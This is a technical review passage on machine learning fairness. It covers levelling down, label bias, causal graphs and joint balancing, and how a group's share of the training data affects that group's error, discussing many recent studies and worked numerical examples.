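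Levelling down happens because most fairness criteria require equal rates without specifying how high they should be. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that satisfies the criterion. Changing the least certain predictions in both groups reduces accuracy the least, so the true positive rate rises in one group and falls in the other.

Mittelstadt and colleagues saw this pattern when they ran the reweighting example from IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit on German credit data. The gap closed partly because results for women improved and partly because results for men got worse. The men's loss may have been unavoidable, since reweighting can reduce one group's errors by increasing another's. But reporting only the size of the gap would hide that loss, as well as the harm in Ionescu and colleagues' simulation, where the gap narrowed mainly because the model missed more cases in the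 minority.

Losses of this kind are common. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested a range of methods for reducing bias. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's true positive rate rose by a large amount in 22% to 88% of tasks, and the advantaged group's fell by a large amount in 25% to 63%. Results can also get worse for every group. In tests on CheXpert chest X-rays, *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) found that removing demographic information sometimes reduced gaps, even to zero, because the models became worse at diagnosis.

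Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equality. For example, a hospital could require a model to detect at least 85% of cancers in each group, and choose the most accurate model that does so. But a model can meet such a minimum by flagging more healthy people, so the hospital must also decide how many false alarms it will accept.

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) reaches a related conclusion in a mathematical model of decisions such as accepting or rejecting applicants. Giving more weight to the worst-off group's outcome never lowers either group's acceptance rate, but giving more weight to closing the gap can lower the advantaged group's rate.

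### When the test labels are biased

All these measures compare predictions with recorded labels, which may be poor substitutes for the true condition. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) examines a programme that offered extra care to patients with high predicted medical spending. Spending was a proxy for need, but Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them at the same level of health. The data were 48,784 patient-years of synthetic records modelled on those of real patients.

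When race was not an input to the model, Black patients had more chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk score, which suggests that they needed more care. Yet the model appeared to favor Black patients when judged by spending, because White patients with the same score went on to have higher spending. When Mhasawade and colleagues added race to the inputs, the gap in spending nearly disappeared and the gap in chronic conditions widened. A developer who chose weights to close the spending gap could harm Black patients in the same way.

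When the true condition Y* causes the recorded label Y, Mhasawade and colleagues call the label unbiased if Y ⟂ A | Y*, meaning that labeling does not depend on group A among people with the same true condition. If groups with the same score differ in their risk of an unbiased label, they also differ in their risk of the true condition. However, random labeling errors can hide a difference in the true condition, so finding no difference in the label is weaker evidence. If the label is biased, a model whose scores correspond to the same risk of the label in every group will usually not do so for the true condition.

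To detect the problem, a developer needs at least one other measure that is unbiased. Mhasawade and colleagues used the number of chronic conditions, although this count may also be biased if patients with less access to doctors have more undiagnosed illness.

Some error measures remain correct when labels are biased, depending on the kind of labelling error. Suppose 20% of each group is ill, and a model flags 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people in both groups. In group 1, the records miss a random quarter of ill people. The measured true positive rate is still 80%, because the recorded cases are a random sample of the real ones. But the measured false positive rate rises from 20% to 23.5%, because some people recorded as healthy are ill. The share of positive predictions that appear correct falls from 50% to 37.5%. A developer who trusted these figures might try to fix a model that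 already satisfies equalized odds.

The opposite error, recording some negatives as positive, distorts the true positive rate instead. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) shows that with such errors, a model that satisfies demographic parity or equal false positive rates on the biased labels also does so on the correct ones, but a model with equal true positive rates on the biased labels may not have them on the correct ones.

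Biased labels can even make a growing gap appear to shrink. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) trained models to outline regions in photographs of faces. They shrank the outlines in the training data for some of the women, then measured how closely the models' outlines overlapped with the altered outlines and with the correct ones.

| Share of women's outlines altered | Gap measured on altered outlines | Gap measured on correct outlines |
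|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |

When half the women's outlines were altered, training penalties for demographic parity and equalized odds barely changed the true gap, leaving it at 5.6 to 5.8 points.

Parikh and colleagues also tested a way to find such errors without correct labels, by looking for places where a model's high-confidence predictions differ from the recorded outline. As they raised the share of altered outlines from zero to 50%, the estimated error rate for women rose from 3.1% to 15.0%, while the rate for men stayed at about 3%. The method was less able to detect the errors when they altered every woman's outline, because the model had learned to reproduce them. A hospital that suspects widespread labelling errors in one group therefore needs experts to relabel at least some of its test data.

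## Why the causal graph is hard to establish

A developer can use the conditions for joint balancing only if they know the causal graph. To draw it, they need to know which features identify the label, which other attributes are associated with it, whether the features cause the label or the reverse, and who belongs to which group. They can rarely answer these questions from a collection of images or text, and some would remain unanswered even with perfect records.

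### Missing features, attributes and group labels

With tabular data, such as a spreadsheet of loan applications, a developer who knows the graph can point to the columns that make up X_core and X_attr. Images and text have no such columns, so an algorithm has to isolate these parts, as Schrouff and colleagues note. Jones and Glocker add that proving an algorithm has found X_core requires fairly strong assumptions.

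Suppose an image depends on two hidden quantities, c and a, that are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Their sum and difference are then also independent and normal with equal variance, so nobody can tell from the images alone whether the underlying features are c and a, or c + a and c − a.

Labels help narrow down which features could be X_core only if the developer already knows the graph, because X_core is independent of the attribute under different conditions in causal and anti-causal tasks. But the developer can't check the graph without first identifying those features.

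Relevant attributes may be missing too. Researchers could find the chest drains behind a gap between men and women by looking at the X-rays, but many social causes can't be seen this way. The Adult dataset, a widely used extract of US census records, lists people's education, occupation and working hours, and whether they earn more than $50,000. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) points out that the dataset has no direct record of inherited wealth, discrimination or unequal access to education, all of which may affect income.

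Even when group labels exist, they can be coarse. Jones and Glocker had only two race categories, White and non-White, when they measured how well race can be predicted from chest X-rays. In CheXpert, the label for an enlarged heart is more common in Black patients than in Asian patients, so weights computed for all non-White patients together would be wrong for both groups. Balancing tolerates a fair number of random errors in group labels, but merging two groups introduces a systematic error.

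### Whether the features cause the label

Medical imaging looks anti-causal because the true condition, Y*, produces the visible signs. But the place of the recorded label, Y, in the graph depends on where it came from. If it comes from a biopsy, the graph is

X_core ← Y* → Y.

If it comes from a radiologist's report, the radiologist looked at the image before writing it, so the graph is closer to

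Y* → X_core → Y.

Jones and colleagues suggest this second structure for segmentation, in which someone outlines a region by looking at the image.

Joint balancing can have opposite effects under the two graphs. Suppose that the model can identify which of two equally large groups a person belongs to, and that 20% of the first group and 10% of the second have a positive label because the disease really is more common in the first.

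Suppose the biopsy labels are accurate and two patients, one from each group, have the same visible signs. These signs are six times as common in ill people as in healthy people. The patient from the first group has a 60% chance of disease and the patient from the second has a 40% chance, but a model trained on jointly balanced data predicts 51% for both.

Suppose the labels come from reports, and the radiologist relies only on the image and would call a certain scan positive half the time for patients in either group. The ideal prediction on the original data is then 50% for both groups. Joint balancing creates a group difference by changing it to 41% for the first group and 61% for the second.

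Asking how the labels were produced often settles the causal direction between the inputs and the labels. The answer may still be mixed, since a radiologist who knows the patient's history will use it along with the image to choose a label.

### Two explanations for the same records

Jones and Glocker argue that for any training set, someone could construct opposing causal models that fit the data equally well but call for different treatment. Part of the reason is simple algebra. We can write any distribution of inputs, labels and groups as

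P(A) P(Y | A) P(X | Y, A) or P(A) P(X | A) P(Y | X, A).

The label produces the input in the first version, and the second reverses this. Both fit the data perfectly because neither is missing an arrow. Unrecorded variables such as Y* make more graphs possible.

For example, suppose records show a disease in 20% of group 0 and 10% of group 1. The difference may be real. Or 20% of both groups may be ill, with the records missing half the cases in group 1. Scans might seem to offer a way to decide. Suppose there are 10,000 people in each group, and some of their scans show a particular sign of the disease:

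| Label and scan | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, sign visible | 1,600 | 800 |
| Ill, no sign | 400 | 200 |
| Healthy, sign visible | 800 | 1,600 |
| Healthy, no sign | 7,200 | 7,400 |

The sign appears in 10% of the people labelled healthy in group 0 and 17.8% of those in group 1. Missed cases would explain the difference if 1,000 of the 9,000 people labelled healthy in group 1 were actually ill and 800 of those 1,000 showed the sign. But the labels could also be accurate, and the sign could be more common among healthy people in group 1, as dense tissue can be on breast scans. Both explanations fit every number in the table.

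Joint balancing changes the predictions in the same way whichever explanation is right. For people with the sign, and a model that can identify the group, the figures are:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from original data | 67% | 33% |
| Prediction from balanced data | 59% | 44% |
| True risk if the labels are accurate | 67% | 33% |
| True risk if half of group 1's cases are missing | 67% | 67% |

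If the labels are accurate, balancing makes both predictions worse. If cases are missing, balancing improves the prediction for group 1 but worsens the one for group 0.

Suppose a hospital offers a further test to anyone with a predicted risk above 40%. Balancing extends the offer to the 2,400 people in group 1 who show the sign. If the labels are accurate, 800 of them are ill and 1,600 are healthy. If cases are missing from the labels, 1,600 are ill and 800 are healthy.

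The hospital could settle the matter by retesting 100 people in group 1 who show the sign but have a "healthy" label. It should find almost no disease if the labels are accurate, and about 50 cases if half are missing.

### Learning a graph from data, experts or language models

Causal discovery algorithms search a dataset for independences and rule out graphs that conflict with them, but several graphs usually remain. According to *A Local Method for Satisfying Interventional Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graphs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), two graphs imply the same independences if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no direct link. For example, reversing both arrows in the chain from rain to wet roads to longer braking distances would imply the same independences, even though it would make braking distance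 the cause of rain. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) reports that three algorithms had this problem on the Adult data, leaving the direction of some links unresolved.

Different algorithms can also produce different graphs from the same data. Zanna and colleagues ran three on the Adult data. In the PC graph, sex affected income both directly and through variables such as marital status and working hours. The GES graph had a direct path to income from sex but none from race. The FCI graph had a fully directed path to income only from marital status. Some of this variation is expected, because FCI allows for unrecorded common causes and so supports fewer firm conclusions.

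Zanna and colleagues warn against concluding that race does not affect income just because a method found no path from race to income. They propose that analysts attach a short document called a Causal Card to each fairness claim. The card would list the assumptions and omissions that matter and classify the claim as stable, sensitive to assumptions or unresolved.

Experts can supply a graph instead, but it is unclear how to check it. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, worked with a specialist to draw one for a dataset of 299 heart-failure patients. Four discovery algorithms each recovered only 6 to 10 of its 27 links, even counting links that pointed the wrong way. The estimated direct effect of gender on death was −6.9% with the specialist's graph and +3.2% with one of the discovered graphs, but neither estimate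 was distinguishable from zero. The low agreement does not show which graph is wrong, because the dataset is small and the specialist's graph contains loops, which causal graphs of this kind do not allow.

Language models are a third source. *From Guess2Graph* (2025) suggests using them in place of experts when a graph is too large to specify by hand, but stresses that both can be wrong. In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on an 11-variable graph of Alzheimer's disease. In the reference graph, sex affects a cognitive test score only through brain volume.

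They asked for the graph in three ways, five times each. In 12 of the 15 runs, the resulting graph led to a different conclusion about the effect of sex than the reference did. The method with the most accurate graphs overall was wrong on this point all five times because it always left out one of the 19 arrows, the one from sex to brain volume. Without that arrow, the whole effect disappears. High overall accuracy therefore gives a developer little assurance about the one path their decision depends on.

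Newer models do much better. In *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the names of the variables in 12 fairness problems, listing them in five different orders for each problem. Its graph matched the reference graph in 51 of 60 attempts, compared with 36 for the best open-weight model tested. All nine mismatches came from two problems with ambiguous variable names. One of these problems was about removing online posts, and its variable "message content" could mean what the author wanted to say, which doesn't necessarily depend on their language, or the words they wrote, which do. A developer could avoid some of these mismatches by defining each variable.

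This test is less informative about balancing, because whether balancing works depends on which arrows are missing from the graph, and the researchers used a template that leaves out very few. The template has an arrow from each outcome to every later one, so the model only had to separate background variables from outcomes and put the outcomes in order.

### Deciding which paths are unfair

Even a correct graph does not show which paths a model should be allowed to use. Jones and colleagues recommend consulting a medical ethicist. Okanović and colleagues let the user choose the paths, using the legal idea of business necessity, which covers factors that a decision-maker can justify using even if they lead to a difference between groups. A user could, for example, keep the effect of sex on salary that runs through education and remove the rest.

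Joint balancing offers no such choice, because it removes the whole association between attribute and label. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) recounts a well-known case where this matters, graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. But within departments, the rates were roughly equal or slightly favoured women, who applied more often to the competitive departments.

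Balancing the data jointly by sex and admission would raise women's odds of admission relative to men's by 46% in every department. This gives women an unjustified advantage if the choice of department is a fair reason for the overall gap. But someone might reasonably see it as a partial remedy if schools had steered girls away from subjects with more places. We cannot use the admissions data to decide between these views.

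### Whether race or sex can be a cause

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also object to drawing an arrow from sex to choice of department at all. Causal graphs assume modularity, meaning that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that could change while the others stayed the same. They argue that social categories do not meet this assumption.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex to religion. They argue that belief in the Pope's infallibility is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, rather than an effect of Catholicism. An individual Catholic can reject the belief, but if the Church abandoned it, "Catholic" would mean something different. In the same way, they argue, the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means as a social category. They call such relations constitutive, and think researchers should map them before debating which treatment is discriminatory. On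 their view, estimating the effect of sex while holding choice of department fixed treats sex and department as separate, although they partly define each other.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) reviews several replies, most of them about race. Greiner and Rubin treat other people's perception of race as the cause, and Weinberger treats signals of race as the cause. Sen and Wasow divide race into components, any of which can cause worse treatment. Tolbert takes no position on whether race is a cause.

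Mossé and colleagues keep race as a cause but describe it at two levels. They compare race to redness, using the example of a bird trained to peck at red objects. The bird pecks at a crimson object because it is crimson, and also because it is red. Changing the object from red to blue must also change its exact shade, but redness is still a cause of the pecking. Similarly, race is a high-level description of many lower-level features and social relations, and changing race means changing some of these.

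Mossé and colleagues' main example is an experiment in which researchers sent employers CVs with randomly assigned names. CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. On this account, the experiment changed race by changing one of the features that make it up. To use the account, researchers have to state which features make up race. Different lists of features can lead to different verdicts about discrimination, and Mossé and colleagues accept that choosing between the lists requires a moral judgement.

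Joint balancing does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. Its weights use only recorded groups and labels, and the conditions for its success are statistical independences, so nobody has to imagine changing a person's race or sex. The dispute does affect how a developer divides up the input, because calling a feature an effect of the group is contested if the feature partly defines the group.

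### Working with part of the graph

A developer may not need the whole graph, because Corollary 4.3 requires only two independences in the original data. With tabular data, the developer can test both after deciding which columns belong to X_core.

In the example with two explanations, if X_core is the visible sign, it should be equally common in both groups among people with the same label. It appears in 10% of "healthy" people in group 0 and 17.8% in group 1, so the condition fails. Without knowing which explanation is right, the developer learns that joint balancing has no guarantee here. They still need to know which one is right before choosing a remedy, because relabelling is called for only if the labels miss cases.

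Such tests need enough data to detect a dependence. With only 100 "healthy" people per group, a typical result would be that 10 people in one group and 18 in the other have the sign, a difference that a standard test would not count as significant. Failing to find a dependence in a small dataset is therefore weak evidence that balancing will work.

Other methods accept that some arrows are uncertain. Li and colleagues train a model to satisfy interventional fairness,

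P(Ŷ | do(A=a)) = P(Ŷ | do(A=a′)),

where do(A=a) means setting the attribute to a from outside. In other words, changing the attribute should not change the distribution of predictions. Estimating this effect requires knowing the direct causes of A, but in a partly known graph some of its neighbours could be either causes or effects.

The method lists every set of A's neighbours that could be its causes and estimates the effect of A for each set. It then trains the model to predict accurately while keeping the largest of these effects small. When the uncertainty comes only from the data, the undecided neighbours in a set must all be directly linked to one another. Otherwise they would form a new collider, which the discovery algorithm would have detected. With three undecided neighbours, only two of which are linked, five of the eight possible sets qualify.

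This approach still needs recorded variables and correct knowledge of which ones are linked. It also adds little for attributes such as sex at birth, which nothing else in the data causes. For these attributes, interventional fairness is the same as demographic parity if there is no selection or unrecorded common cause. The approach is more useful for attributes such as marital status, which other recorded variables may influence.

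*On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* checks whether a fairness practice gives consistent results across equivalent and slightly altered graphs. A developer could do the same with joint balancing by simulating data from each plausible graph. If balancing helps in all of them, the developer doesn't need to know which one is right.

### Diagnosing a failure on CelebA

Schrouff and colleagues did not draw a full causal graph before trying to work out why joint balancing left a gap between groups in the blond-hair task on CelebA. They tested every model on balanced data.

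| Training | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.791 | 0.314 ± 0.093 | 0.243 |
| Balanced data | 0.839 | 0.674 ± 0.088 | 0.125 |
| Balanced data, after pre-training | 0.874 | 0.726 ± 0.037 | 0.111 |
| Original data, with equalized-odds penalty | 0.813 | 0.146 ± 0.172 | 0.001 |

They assumed that the task was anti-causal, which left three suspects: a poor internal representation, entangled features or a second attribute.

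Since pre-training had helped so little, they discounted the representation as the cause and used the penalty to choose between the other two explanations. If features were entangled, the penalty should push the model towards the core features, and performance should level off. If a second attribute was involved, worst-group accuracy should fall sharply, as it had for the digits with a green cross. It fell to 0.146, so they inferred that another attribute was affecting the results.

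Balancing clearly helped, since it raised worst-group accuracy by 0.36, about four times the variation between runs. The evidence for a hidden attribute is much weaker. With the penalty, worst-group accuracy varied between runs by more than its average, and its fall from 0.314 was no larger than that variation.

The fall may simply mean that the model called nearly everyone "not blond". An equalized-odds gap of 0.001 means that the model's average output was almost the same for men and women with the same hair colour. A model that gave nearly everyone the same label would produce this gap, and its accuracy would be about 0.81 if a fifth of the test pictures showed blond hair. A hidden attribute could cause such a collapse, but so could an overly strong penalty, or too few blond men in the training data for the penalty to work properly.

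Schrouff and colleagues looked for another recorded attribute that was strongly correlated with hair colour in the balanced data and found none. They suggest that several small effects may add up, or that the attribute is unrecorded. The balanced training set also had only 4,096 pictures, so the remaining gap may be due to a lack of data. If worst-group accuracy kept rising when the model was trained on larger balanced sets, there would be less reason to suspect a hidden attribute.

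## Training experiments and predictions from a model's representations

A developer who can't establish the causal graph can instead measure what balancing does. They train the same model several times on datasets of equal size, changing only the share of examples from each group, and compare each group's error on a common test set. Researchers call this share the group's allocation:

α_g = n_g / n,

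where n_g is the number of training examples from group g and n is the fixed total. Fixing n separates the effect of a group's share from the effect of having more data overall. It also limits the size of the experiment, because an allocation of 100% requires n examples from one group.

Group balancing by subsampling gives each of two groups a 50% allocation. Balancing by weights is different because it adds no new examples. Suppose a group supplies 1,000 of 10,000 training examples. Raising its allocation to 50% brings in 4,000 more people from that group, whereas weighting counts each of the original 1,000 people five times.

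### A scaling law for group error

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for how a group's error depends on its allocation:

error_g ≈ σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g.

The n_g term shrinks as the group's own data grow, and the n term shrinks as data from any group are added. The constant δ_g is the error that would remain with unlimited data.

For example, suppose two groups have different baseline incomes, but education and experience raise income by the same amounts in both. A model can learn a group's baseline only from that group's members, but it can learn the effects of education and experience from members of both groups. A group's allocation has no effect on its error if σ_g is zero, and data from the other group don't reduce its error if τ_g is zero.

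When p and q are the same for every group, the formula also gives the allocation that minimises average error across the population. Each group's share of the training data should be proportional to (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)), where γ_g is its share of the population. If a minority makes up 10% of the population, σ_g is the same in both groups and p = 1, the minority should make up 25% of the training data, compared with about 10% under random sampling and 50% under balancing.

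Rolf and colleagues tested different allocations of training data between groups on five datasets: photographs of animals and vehicles, skin lesions, book reviews, online courses and incomes. Average error changed little over the middle range of allocations, but the error in each group often changed considerably. For the photographs and skin lesions, average error rose sharply when one group was nearly absent. Weighting helped most in those extreme cases, but less than a better allocation did. Weighting had little effect on the course and income data and made predictions worse on the book reviews.

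The formula matched the general shape of the results, but its parameters were unstable. For reviews of fantasy books, the fitted group term was 0.62² × n_g^(−0.02). As n_g grows from 2,500 to 50,000, this term falls only from 0.33 to 0.31, so it is hard to distinguish from the constant δ_g. The estimate of δ_g was therefore close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.72. Many sets of parameters fit the same results about equally well but give different forecasts for larger datasets.

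Rolf and colleagues found that the allocation the formula recommends can depend heavily on the pilot sample. They fitted the formula to a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each of two genres, then used it to choose the allocation that should minimise the worst-group error, which is the larger of the two groups' errors. They repeated this with ten different pilot samples. The recommended share of one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a new dataset of 5,000 reviews, and from 0.002% to 82% for one of 40,000. On average, the recommended allocations still gave a lower worst-group error than equal shares or population shares, but a developer with only one pilot sample could get a very poor recommendation.

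The formula also assumes that extra data never hurt. The skin-lesion images came from several studies, one of which supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 were benign. Leaving that study out of training raised the AUC on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

### Adding patients from other hospitals

Hospitals that need more data from a small group often have to get it elsewhere. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested the effect of adding outside data, using intensive care records from 12 US hospitals in the eICU database. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 patients and tested it on 400, then added 1,000 training patients from another hospital and measured how accuracy changed for each racial group. This design doubles the training data and brings in patients from a different source, so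 it doesn't isolate the effect of allocation as a fixed-budget experiment would.

With logistic regression, the change in a group's share had no statistically significant link with the change in its accuracy. A second experiment added only one racial group's patients from the other hospital. Neither the number of patients added nor their similarity to the original hospital's patients predicted the change in accuracy. The main exception was for Black patients when the model was an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, in which case all three quantities had a significant link with accuracy.

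Small test groups limit what the study could detect. One hospital had only 41 Black patients among its 2,762 records, so a test set of 400 would include about six. Changing the prediction for one of them would change the group's accuracy by 17 percentage points. Tan and colleagues averaged their results over five splits of the data, which reduces this noise. But even if the splits covered all 41 patients, the standard error would be about 5 points for a model that is 90% accurate. The study could therefore have missed a useful effect of adding data.

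A second set of tests, on the MIMIC-IV hospital records, adds little. The table of correlations appears to pair each group's share with a different group's accuracy. For example, it lists accuracy changes for Asian patients that another table and the text give for Black patients. Pairing the figures correctly still gives no significant correlation for four of the five groups. For Asian patients, the correlation is about 0.8, but their share never changed by more than 0.4 percentage points, so something else about the added data probably explains the correlation.

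Tan and colleagues found a clearer pattern with mean discrepancy, the gap between the share of a group that a model predicts to be positive and the share that really is. If FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives among N people, then

mean discrepancy = |FP − FN| / N and error rate = (FP + FN) / N.

The discrepancy cannot exceed the error rate. For instance, if 20% of a group are positive and the model predicts that only 5% are, at least 15% of its predictions for the group must be wrong. Among minority groups, accuracy tended to rise when added data reduced the discrepancy.

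Part of this correlation is automatic, because the discrepancy and the error rate depend on the same mistakes. If a model makes no false positives, the two are equal. Calculating the discrepancy also requires a trained model and labelled patients, so it can't be used to choose which hospital's data to add before training.

Tan and colleagues also recalibrated the models, using 200 held-out patients to adjust the predicted probabilities to match observed rates. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst choice of hospital to add. Each cell shows the change without recalibration before the arrow and with recalibration after it.

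| Patients | Best hospital | Median hospital | Worst hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +4.2 → +3.4 | +0.6 → +1.5 | −4.1 → −5.9 |
| Other | +6.1 → +8.7 | +1.2 → +0.1 | −3.4 → −13.0 |
| White | +2.3 → +2.8 | +0.7 → +2.2 | −3.4 → +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that combining data selection with recalibration generally works best and also improves the worst outcomes. The table supports the second claim only for White patients. For the "Other" group, recalibration made the worst outcome much worse, possibly because so few of the 200 held-out patients belonged to that group.

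The differences between hospitals may also be partly due to chance. If adding data had no effect and measurement noise had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the best of 12 hospitals would appear to improve accuracy by about 4 points and the worst to reduce it by about 4. The figures for Black patients without recalibration look much like this.

### Allocation matters for some attributes and not for others

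Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Invariance and Allocation*, returned to fixed budgets and looked for a way to predict the results. They trained a model on a random part of each dataset, then fine-tuned it at allocations from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They repeated each setting nine times, using three initial models and three splits of the data.

The four tasks were to tell odd digits from even, detect fluid around the lungs in MIMIC chest X-rays, identify malignant lesions in HAM10000 skin images and recognise toxic comments in Civil Comments. The researchers divided the examples by a total of 25 attributes across these datasets, including a random split of each as a control.

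They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on positive examples and its accuracy on negative ones. To summarise each experiment, they fitted a straight line to each group's balanced accuracy against its share of the fine-tuning data, then averaged the two groups' slopes. A slope of 0.10 means that a group's balanced accuracy is about 10 points higher when all the fine-tuning data come from that group than when none do. They had also tried the formula of Rolf and colleagues, but its parameters were unstable here too.

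The slopes ranged from about zero to 0.13. They were generally larger when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network than when they changed only its last layer, as this selection shows:

| Data | Attribute | Slope, whole network | Slope, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin images | Source of the image | 0.129 | 0.020 |
| Skin images | Sex | 0.058 | 0.004 |
| Skin images | Random split | −0.010 | −0.001 |
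| Comments | Mentions sexual orientation | 0.094 | 0.000 |
| Chest X-rays | Frontal or side view | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| Chest X-rays | Portable or fixed scanner | 0.026 | 0.014 |
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Chest X-rays | White or non-White | −0.003 | −0.002 |

The slope for a random split should be zero, so the −0.010 slope for skin images suggests that other slopes of about 0.01 in that dataset could be noise. The near-zero slope for sex in chest X-rays fits Weng and colleagues' earlier finding that changing the sex ratio had little effect for pneumothorax.

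The choice of error measure can change the conclusion. When the researchers retrained only the last layer on skin images, giving an age group more of the data reduced that group's loss but also slightly reduced its balanced accuracy. One possible reason is that 27% of the lesions in patients over 50 were malignant, compared with 8% in younger patients, so changing the age mix also changes how common malignant lesions are in the training data. This shifts the predicted probabilities, which can reduce a group's loss without making the model better at telling that group's malignant lesions from benign ones.

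Alloula and colleagues found that three common assumptions about when extra data helps a group do not hold consistently. Developers often expect a benefit if the group was rare in the original training data, if the model performs poorly on it, or if one label is much more common than the other within it. A few correlations were significant in a single dataset, but some groups that made up less than 20% of the original data gained nothing from a larger allocation, and neither did some of those with the poorest initial performance.

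### Latent separation

Alloula and colleagues proposed the latent separation hypothesis, which holds that the allocation of training data across groups matters when a model represents the groups differently. If a model's internal representation, R, encodes diseased lungs the same way in men and women, the last layer learns the same thing from a man's X-ray as from a woman's. But if R encodes disease differently in frontal and side views, the last layer learns little about one view from examples of the other.

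They measure separation by total variation distance (TV), which for two distributions P₁ and P₂ is

TV(P₁, P₂) = ½ Σ_r |P₁(r) − P₂(r)|.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For example, if a dense patch appears on 10% of healthy scans in one group and 40% in the other, and the representation records only whether there is a patch, the distance between the two groups' healthy scans is 0.3.

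Latent separation is the distance between the groups' representations among examples with the same label, averaged over the labels. If the labels weren't matched, groups with different disease rates would look separated even if the disease looked identical in both. A separation of zero means that the representation R is independent of the group A given the label Y. Any last layer that uses R then satisfies equalized odds, however the training data are allocated between the groups.

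Latent separation differs from subgroup separability. A patient's sex can be predicted almost perfectly from MIMIC X-rays, but a network trained to find fluid around the lungs may discard most of that information from its representations.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 5.3 turns the hypothesis into a bound. Take two last layers trained on the same fixed representation, but with different allocations. Let Acc′ and Acc″ be their overall balanced accuracies on the test population, and add a subscript a for their balanced accuracies in group a. If the separation is at most ε for each label, then

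|Acc′_a − Acc″_a| ≤ 2ε + |Acc′ − Acc″|.

The proof uses the fact that, for a given label, R determines whether the model is correct. The probability of a correct prediction in one group therefore differs from that in the whole population by at most ε. Applying this to both models gives 2ε, and the bound adds the gap between their overall accuracies. In the experiments, overall accuracy hardly changed with allocation, so the 2ε term makes up nearly all of the bound.

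A bound on ordinary accuracy can fail badly when the groups have different shares of positive labels, so the theorem might seem to require equal shares. Suppose the groups are equally large, with 90% positive labels in one and 10% in the other. A model that always answers 1 and a model that always answers 0 are both right half the time overall. But in the mostly positive group, the first is right 90% of the time and the second 10%, even though the separation could be zero.

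The proof in Appendix E avoids this problem by using balanced accuracy. Both constant models then score 50% in every group, and the bound holds without any assumption about label rates. An earlier version of the paper used ordinary accuracy and assumed that re-allocating the data leaves the share of positive labels unchanged, which was true for only 10 of the 25 attributes.

The difference between the two measures matters for realistic models too. Suppose a single input is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 1 for positives and −1 for negatives in both groups. The separation is zero. Now train one ideal predictor only on the group with 90% positive labels and another only on the group with 10%, and test both on the mostly positive group:

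| Trained on | Balanced accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The 90% positive group | 72% | 93% |
| The 10% positive group | 72% | 51% |

The two predictors score the input in the same way but use different cut-offs. As the theorem implies, balanced accuracy doesn't change, but the group's ordinary accuracy falls by 42 points. So when the groups have different label rates, a developer can't ignore allocation just because separation is zero.

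The bound guarantees that a change of allocation has little effect on balanced accuracy when separation is low, but it doesn't guarantee a large effect when separation is high. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, one that equals the label and one that identifies the group. The separation is 1, the highest possible value, but a last layer trained on either group can classify both groups perfectly by using the first number.

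Measuring the distance is also difficult. Alloula and colleagues compress each representation into fewer dimensions, sort the values in each dimension into 50 bins, and average the distances calculated for each dimension. The theorem requires the distance between the full distributions, which can be much larger. Suppose two features are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and they always match in one group and always differ in the other. The distance between the groups is zero for each feature by itself, but the two features together identify the group perfectly.

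Small samples bias the estimated separation upwards. The skin test set has only 175 malignant images, so an even split leaves about 88 in each half. If the 50 bins were equally likely, chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.4 between two random halves. Even the random split of the skin images had an estimated separation above 0.25. A developer should therefore compare any measured separation with the value for random groups of the same size.

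### Tests of the hypothesis

In the simplest test, Alloula and colleagues trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones, and grouped the images either by colour (red or green) or by whether the digit was low or high. In both cases, the groups had equal label rates, equal initial accuracy and equal shares of the original data, so none of the three common explanations predicts a difference. The separation was 0.17 between low and high digits and about half that between colours, close to the value for random groups. As the hypothesis predicts, accuracy on low or high digits fell sharply when their share of the training data approached zero, but accuracy hardly changed with the share of each colour.

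In the X-rays, skin images and comments, separation correlated significantly with how strongly a group's loss depended on allocation. The correlation held with two other distance measures, and when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network or trained it from scratch. The effect of allocation on loss was about ten times as large when they trained from scratch as when they retrained only the last layer.

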